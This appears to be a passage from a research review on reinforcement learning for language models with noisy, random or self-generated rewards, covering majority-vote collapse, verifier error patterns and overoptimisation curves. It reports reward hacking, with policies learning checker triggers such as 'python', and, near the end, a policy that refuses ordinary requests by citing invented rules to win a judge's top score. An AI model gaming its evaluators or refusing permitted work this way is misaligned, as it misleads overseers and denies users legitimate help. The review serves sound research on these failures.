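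The team then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. This is strong evidence that memorization inflates the MATH-500 results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this happens because uninformative rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

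Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was too low, because Qwen's official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, considerably lowers the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to its score without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

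TTRL's results show signs of the same problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 questions and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty. A lack of mathematical skill wouldn't explain a lower score on easier questions. On the easiest questions, the average output shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training, so part of the 45-point gain there probably came from learning to finish an answer within the 3,072-token limit.

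### A model strong enough to gain anyway

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rejects both explanations as incomplete. The researchers derived an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping made the policy more confident, but that alone did not guarantee better answers. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model, so Qwen-Math's memorization of the benchmark can't fully explain them.

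Their alternative is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. Randomness does harm when it rewards a wrong output or penalises a right one, and a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong outputs to reward by accident. This helps explain why weak models suffer more. The source of the improvement is less clear because, as Shao and colleagues note, if most of the rewarded outputs are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

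The most informative test so far used models whose development is public. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on the same outputs with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Each row in the table covers 16 runs.

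| Version that wrote the outputs | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The problems were new, so a leaked benchmark can't account for all of the gains. The number of wrong outputs that happened to get a reward can't either, because both versions trained on the same ones. Something in the later version made it respond differently. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, it never passed 23%. The instruction seems to bring out mathematical behaviour that even random updates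 can strengthen.

The table supports training without labels much less than its last column suggests. In the second row, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, and someone with no labels couldn't tell which of the 16 runs to keep. The average effect of random rewards also varied across twelve later-stage checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Correct rewards were far more dependable, and raised even the earlier version by 79.5 points on average.

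### What happens in longer runs

Votes and confidence carry more information than a coin toss, but He and colleagues show mathematically why they should eventually stop helping. If *p* is the share of outputs that give the majority answer, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best response to one round of voting raises that share to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer doesn't change, the policy ends up giving it every time, whether it is right or wrong. The team extends the argument to confidence rewards and calls the effect sharpening.

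In 25 small experiments, the researchers trained a model on a single problem with a confidence reward. In 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In two, the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one, from right to wrong.

On a large training set, sharpening first improves accuracy and then reduces it. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 maths problems with majority voting. Early on, this matched or beat training with true labels, but accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Changing the batch size, temperature, KL penalty and number of votes mostly affected when the collapse came. With the most stable settings, it came at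 around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose.

How soon training collapses depends heavily on the starting model. Under majority voting, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of the Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with true labels. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of a model before a full run. The test needs true labels, although they call it label-free, because it defines collapse by comparing the rewards with true ones.

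Small training sets are an exception. Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Scores on AIME 2024 and another competition set improved even when the 32 training problems were chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong. He and colleagues think the model memorises a few answers without changing much else. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on small benchmarks, looks so much better than majority voting on a large corpus. It also limits the method to adapting a model to a small set of questions.

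Average scores can also hide damage. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models trained by majority vote lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### How much outside checking is enough

Several teams have tried to prevent collapse without adding outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and penalises answers that are probably wrong. Other methods give partial credit to minority answers or update only the tokens where the model is least certain. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such measures delay collapse but can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when self-generated labels can be trusted.

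A small amount of outside checking works much better. Gupta and Joshi describe one method, JURY-RL, that checks the majority answer with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, before rewarding it. JURY-RL matched training with true labels on three models, with averages over nine benchmarks such as 35.40 and 35.56. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random.

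The outside check can help even when most of the outputs it approves are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses a tool-based check to reweight the votes. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the outputs the check approved were correct, but the method beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

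Suppose 10 of 64 outputs give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right one, and the other 48 are scattered. The check approves 2 of the 10, 5 of the 6, and 9 of the 48, so 5 of its 16 approvals (31%) are correct. If each approved output counts as three votes and each unapproved output as one, the right answer beats the common wrong one 16 to 14. However, discarding every unapproved output made results worse in the study.

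Some tasks allow an outside check without a stored answer. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. In a study by He and colleagues, the policy judged its own Countdown solutions. The accuracy of its verdicts dipped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, then recovered, while the true reward kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model went from just above 60% to more than 80%. The result depends on checking being much easier than solving, which is true of arithmetic puzzles and formal proofs but not of legal advice.

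### What would settle the dispute

A convincing test of whether outside labels can be left out needs several model families, starting scores measured with a good prompt, and problems that the models can't have seen, either newly written or randomly generated. Further gains for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 would be weak evidence. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

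Each experiment should include a run with random rewards, repeated several times, to show how much of a gain comes from the reward being tested. The effect of random rewards varies even among Qwen models, and in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment they barely helped Qwen3-1.7B. Shao and colleagues themselves warn, in the 2026 revision of their paper, that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

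Finally, the runs have to be long, because a policy trained on votes could match one trained on true labels at step 200 and still collapse by step 1,000. Mao and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions, with new problems, several models and many repeated runs. But they stop at 500 steps and compare only random and correct rewards, so they don't show how much better than random rewards votes or confidence would do on the same problems, or for how long.

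## Does the amount of error matter, or its pattern?

Every source of reward makes mistakes. A rule may reject a correct answer written as a decimal, a judge may credit a vague answer, and a majority vote may settle on the wrong number. Several teams have tested how much error training can tolerate by deliberately corrupting the verdicts of an accurate checker. Their results range from almost no harm to total failure, largely because they added different patterns of error.

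### Random errors

Errors are random if the verifier accepts every correct output with one fixed probability and every wrong output with another, regardless of what else the output contains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does in this case. Call the two probabilities a and b, so that J = a − b. Because each reward is 1 or 0, correct outputs earn an average reward of a and wrong ones an average of b. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The expected gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong output is therefore

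(a − b) / σ = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts

Suppose 25% of a policy's outputs are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. J, the difference between those two rates, is 0.7. The judge accepts 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 37.5% of all outputs, so σ, the standard deviation of the reward, is 0.484. Correct outputs get an average advantage of +1.08 and wrong ones −0.36, a gap of 1.45. With a perfect checker, J is 1, σ is 0.433 and the gap is 2.31. The judge's errors shrink the gap by more than a third, but correct outputs still get the higher average advantage. If J is zero, the gap disappears and the policy drifts. If J is negative, training favours wrong outputs.

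Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the share of outputs that are wrong, w:

dw/dt = −η (J / σ) w² (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate. Progress is slow when nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong, and it stops at w = 1, because the policy has no correct output to reinforce. For any positive J, the wrong share keeps falling towards zero. Errors only slow this fall. When J is 0.5, it takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

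The team tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows the results next to the gap the formula gives when 25% of outputs are correct.

| Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Expected gap | Accuracy after training |
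|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 2.31 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.45 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 1.14 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.72 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.20 | 0.2% |

The order of the results matches the order of the gaps, including the two settings with the same J. In those two settings, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. One reason, according to the formula, is that a verifier that rejects most outputs on hard problems produces rewards with a small standard deviation, and dividing by a small number enlarges the gap. This argument for strict verifiers is limited, because the two gaps would swap if 75% of outputs were correct. The formula also assumes large groups. In groups of eight, many more of the strict verifier's groups have tied rewards, which narrows the two gaps to 0.72 and 0.62.

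Rad and colleagues connect the same result to a different part of their analysis, on the end of training. In that analysis, the share of wrong outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct output, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. This would favour the lenient verifier, which did worse in the experiment. However, the policy solved 15% of its problems, so it was far from the end of training, and the experiment is a weak test of this prediction.

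The experiment also doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. At J = 0.7, the policy gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 under clean rewards, and the team leaves open where longer runs would end. The drop at J = −0.1 is also far larger than a J so close to zero would suggest. The team attributes this to the policy writing longer outputs as it deteriorates. More of them then hit the length limit and score 0, even if they were heading for a right answer, which lowers J further.

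The analysis depends on several assumptions that real training often breaks. It treats each question separately, and J can be negative on some questions even when it averages 0.7. It also leaves out the KL penalty. With a KL penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J, so noise does lower the final accuracy. Most importantly, the analysis assumes that a verifier's errors don't depend on what the policy writes.

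### Flipping whole questions or single outputs

The best-known evidence that training tolerates noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues' *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, the older kind of algorithm that uses a second model to predict the reward. They flipped the reward of every output for a random share of the questions. With clean rewards, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions flipped, which makes J 0.2, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

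In another experiment, the team rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", without checking its answers. The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the outputs grew too long to finish. Most of the climb from 5% to 72% therefore needed no information about which answers were right. Wu and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, list this work among results that failed to carry over to Llama and OLMo models.

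Lv and colleagues' own runs with Llama 3.1 8B support that criticism. With 30% of questions flipped, the model's accuracy fell to zero, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, but chance may also have played a part. The equation above describes the average update, and individual updates vary around it because each group is a small sample. A weak model starts with few correct outputs, and if random updates remove those, it has no correct outputs left to reinforce.

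Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts for whole questions because they expected flipping those for single outputs to have little effect on the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares the two directly and finds the reverse. Its experiments used MBPP (374 training problems, 90 validation problems and three tests per problem), and the reward was the share of tests passed. The table shows the final validation reward when 10% of verdicts were wrong. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

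| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every verdict on a question | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all outputs to a question | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All three tests, for one output | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each test result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Some of these figures come from one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but single-output flips did worse in both models. A flip that affects a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. With a flip rate of f, the policy gets the right advantages with probability 1 − f and their opposites with probability f, so the average update is 1 − 2f times the clean one. At a 20% flip rate, that is 60% of the clean update, in the same direction.

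Single-output flips also disturb groups that should have no effect on training. Suppose all eight outputs to a question are correct. Clean rewards are all 1 and a whole-group flip makes them all 0, so the advantages are zero in both cases. If each output instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip, and training then pushes the policy away from randomly chosen correct outputs. These pushes cancel out over time, but they add noise to every update and become more frequent as the policy improves and produces more all-correct groups.

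Verifiers with the same error rates can therefore give different signals. Suppose a verifier rejects correct outputs 10% of the time and accepts wrong ones 10% of the time, and each mistake applies to every output of that kind in a group. If the two mistakes always happen together, 90% of groups keep their advantages and 10% have them reversed. If they happen independently, 81% keep them, 1% have them reversed, and 18% become ties. The average update is the same in both cases, but updates vary much less from group to group in the second.

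Qwen3 8B's average reward stayed within one point of the clean result at whole-group flip rates up to 20%, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than the clean result. An output with no code block always received −0.25, including in flipped groups, so the policy had a clean signal about format even at a 50% flip rate. Part of its improvement came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

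Real checkers probably fall between the two designs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight outputs to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although some of that correlation may only reflect the question's difficulty. They also describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training set-up.

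### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier is wrong, they can correct for the errors on average with simple arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with (r − b) / J, where b is again the share of wrong outputs accepted. For the judge with J = 0.7 and b = 0.2, an accepted output gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a correct output and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker. Using this method requires knowing both error rates. It also becomes unstable as J shrinks. At J = 0.1, for example, the division makes every reward, and every error, ten times as large.

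The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, here 0.1. It multiplies the update for an accepted output by 0.1 and for a rejected one by 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. For a correct output, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. For a wrong one, it is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the updates for wrong outputs make them less likely, and those for correct outputs cancel out. Correct outputs still gain the probability that wrong ones lose, because the probabilities must add up to one.

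The researchers estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model review a random sample of the outputs that the rules rejected. Suppose the rules accept 300 outputs and reject 700, and the model overturns 5 of the 70 rejections it reviews. That implies about 50 false rejections, so the rate is 50 / 350, or 14%. This estimate assumes that the small model's reviews are correct.

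GRPO's normalisation would cancel the backward correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 1.14 and −0.29 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. The researchers therefore pass the corrected values straight to the optimiser. The table shows average accuracy over six maths benchmarks when they used the forward correction on a real rule-based checker.

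| Policy | Rules only | Rules, with a model rechecking rejections | Rechecking plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking alone lowered the average for three of the four policies, whereas Xu and colleagues found gains with the same small model on questions chosen for their false rejections.

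The researchers also tried errors that broke the assumptions behind their method. The false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false positive rate of 20% throughout. J was therefore positive for every format, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% with uncorrected training. The corrected versions reached 31.2% (backward) and 31.9% (forward) from the same verdicts. The verdicts evidently contained enough information to learn from, so the uncorrected run must have failed because of how it used them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which would fit that explanation.

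### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

If a judge accepts every wrong output containing a particular word, the policy can learn to use that word. Egashira and colleagues call such errors systematic, meaning that they depend on the question and the output as well as on whether the answer is right. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong outputs at random may have the same error rate at first, but its errors have no pattern for the policy to learn.

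To study specific faults in isolation, the team built them into a perfect checker. The task was to compute sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because these have exact answers and the supply of new questions is unlimited. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B base models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four outputs per question. They separately recorded the true reward from the perfect checker. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

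| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that display a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
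| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends near the clean result. In a plateau, it improves but stalls well below the clean result. In a collapse, the true reward falls, here almost to zero. The label "delay" fits one row only loosely, since OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The plateaus also show less improvement than they seem to. The untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% when its outputs are sampled less randomly, so a score of 64.3% reflects only modest progress in arithmetic.

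Systematic false negatives did little damage because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. The policy needs some way around the fault, however, and would learn nothing about a subject if the checker rejected every correct answer in it.

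The "Certainly" and "python" faults are equally easy to exploit, but they changed the policy in different ways. With the first, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as before. With the second, it began to write Python code it could not run and then made up a result, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above. It had learned the whole way of answering that usually goes with the word "python", which worked badly for this task.

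### How a low error rate can end in collapse

Suppose 5% of a policy's wrong outputs contain "python" when training starts. The false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which would count as excellent for a verifier. But in a group of eight where no output is correct and one contains "python", that output gets an advantage of +2.65. Training makes such outputs more common, so the false positive rate rises even though the checker has not changed. The policy also starts using "python" on questions it used to answer correctly. Once every output contains the word, all rewards are 1 and all advantages are 0, so the training signal cannot restore the lost arithmetic.

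The checker accepts every correct output during this process, so J equals 1 minus the false positive rate and can fall no lower than zero. A developer watching for J to drop below zero, the condition for collapse when errors are random, would get no warning.

Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage to predict which faults are dangerous. It is the average advantage, computed from true rewards, of the outputs that contain the trigger, and it is positive if those outputs are correct more often than other outputs for the same question. They trained a separate OLMo policy for each of about 60 three-word triggers. Each trigger appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's outputs. The table gives four examples.

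| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common triggers that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", the model repeated the instructions from its prompt and never gave an answer. When such a trigger was rare, correct outputs displaced it before it could spread. Triggers that appeared with right answers caused plateaus whether common or rare, because the policy learned them along with the arithmetic and then received full reward for every output.

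The starting model matters for the same reason. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to normal. When it earned one 80% of the time, training was much slower, but the policy did not fully collapse.

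A further experiment separates the pattern of errors from their number. The team took the checker that accepted answers close to the true value and changed it to accept near misses on one side only. The one-sided checker makes strictly fewer errors on any set of outputs, but it trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. A one-sided tolerance trains the policy to answer too high or too low, because the accepted answers no longer centre on the true value.

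Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at one step in ten turned plateaus into delays. The policy usually kept using the trigger, but once the faulty checker accepted everything, its steps had no effect and the policy learned only from the perfect checker's steps. When the trigger was "python", using the perfect checker at one step in ten only postponed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker at every second step.

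The main results held over three random seeds, with two other algorithms and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one arithmetic task with invented faults, and a real judge's flaws may be harder to find or less consistent. Gupta and Joshi describe a naturally occurring case with mild effects. Incomplete tests for MBPP inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on unseen problems by only 0.20, and the errors did not grow over 800 steps. Those errors depended on which problems had weak tests, and the policy has no control over which problems it is given.

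### Wrong labels that match a model's mistakes

An answer key can also contain systematic errors, and the harm depends on which wrong answer it lists. If the listed answer is a random number such as 8,431, no output will match it, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it is the policy's usual mistake, training reinforces that mistake, as it does when a majority vote is wrong, and J is negative for that question.

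Zhu and Kang tested labels of this second type in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, from a loss of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The trained policy also did worse than the untrained model when each had several attempts at a problem, which suggests that it had lost some of its range. Only rechecking the labels helped. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because it assumes all wrong outputs are equally likely to be accepted.

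These losses are serious, but much smaller than the theory of random errors suggests. With every label wrong, J should be negative on every question and accuracy should fall towards zero. The losses were smaller partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually correct, as the original key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. Plausible wrong answers may also still reward complete, well-organised solutions. This fits Egashira and colleagues' summary of the same study, which reports that random labels made performance collapse completely, while plausible wrong answers only reduced the gains. However, their summary describes those answers as coming from another language model.

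When errors depend on the output, J can be misleading in both directions. In the "python" experiment, J never fell below zero, but the policy collapsed. With Zhu and Kang's labels, the policy kept much of its ability even though J was negative on most questions.

### Which claims of tolerance survive

The best-supported claim is that a capable model can learn from a verifier whose errors are random, as long as J is clearly positive. This holds for maths, code and arithmetic, and with several algorithms. Performance usually drops by a few points at error rates of 10–20%, and the size of the drop depends on whether errors affect single outputs or whole questions.

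The claim that 40% of rewards can be wrong with little harm has narrow support. It was tested on Qwen models, with rewards flipped for whole questions, on a benchmark where stock phrases earned nearly the same score. It did not hold for Llama with 30% of rewards wrong. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning is a mathematical result that assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, every noisy run ended below the clean one, and a developer with a fixed budget has to accept that loss.

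None of this evidence shows that a low error rate makes a judge trustworthy. Despite its title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports a cautionary result from replacing its unit tests with judge models. The smaller of its two judges, with 4 billion parameters, accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the policy's true reward peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward ended at 0.869. Each judge was tested in only one run.

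Measuring the judge's errors repeatedly during training would show which results apply to it. Every few dozen steps, a trusted checker or an expert would grade a sample of the current policy's outputs, and the developer would compare those grades with the judge's. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training, but in the arithmetic experiments the tolerant checker's false positive rate rose to nearly 100% in about 50 steps. Around 430 wrong outputs at each of two checkpoints are enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 10% four times out of five. The developer should track this rate rather than precision, which shifts with the policy's accuracy.

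If the false positive rate stays flat during training and the wrongly accepted outputs have nothing obvious in common, the results on random errors are a reasonable guide. If the rate rises and those outputs share a phrase, format or length, the policy has probably found a feature that triggers false positives. Scale AI's rubric experiments came close to this test by tracking wrongly credited criteria during training, but they had no comparison with random errors. A second training run could provide one by adding random errors to a perfect checker's verdicts, matching the error rates measured at each step of the first run. Because both runs would have the same amount of error, any difference between the two policies would come from its pattern.

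## When does a policy learn to exploit its judge?

Egashira and colleagues knew which faults to watch for in their arithmetic experiments because they had built them in. Nobody has a list of a real judge's faults, so researchers look for reward hacking by comparing the judge's scores during training with those of a more trusted scorer that doesn't influence training.

### A trusted model in place of people

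Using people as the trusted scorer is expensive, because tracing a curve takes many measurements and each one needs many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

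They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged: it generates n outputs, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Both ways, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the distance from that policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the gain is 0.92 at d = 2, reaches its peak of 1.48 at d = 7.4, and returns to zero at d = 20. If β is 0.15 instead, the gain reaches its peak of 3.0 at d =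 20.

The best-of-n curve, chosen using results for n up to 1,000, then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be exact near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while a single α fitted the reinforcement learning runs for all proxy sizes. A larger proxy therefore mainly postponed the decline. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty left the gold score at any given distance unchanged, so it worked like stopping the run early. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out, enlarging the proxy isn't always feasible, because it usually starts from an extensively pretrained language model.

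Simple noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gold gain of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the variance of the gold scores is three times that of the noise, a one-point rise in the proxy score brings an average rise of 0.75 points in the gold score. This noise makes progress look better than it is but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length even after longer answers stop being better.

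*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats a rubric judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. It describes reward hacking as optimisation that accumulates on the bias term.

If the bias causes the damage, retraining the proxy on fresh outputs should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds β d log k to the final gold score. They warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

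### When the trusted judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with language models as judges. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 outputs that the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had scored from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, and their training data included the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on general user requests for up to 1,200 steps.

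Policies trained with judges that didn't reason repeated the pattern from 2022. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger training judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none of them prevented the fall.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers checked 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained this way. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text confirming that the refusal was correct. The gold judge gave a 9 to one refusal to write a short essay on habits that lead to success.

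The gold judge's prompt already included rules against manipulative outputs, because the team had seen some in early trials. Adding rules against this exact strategy didn't help.

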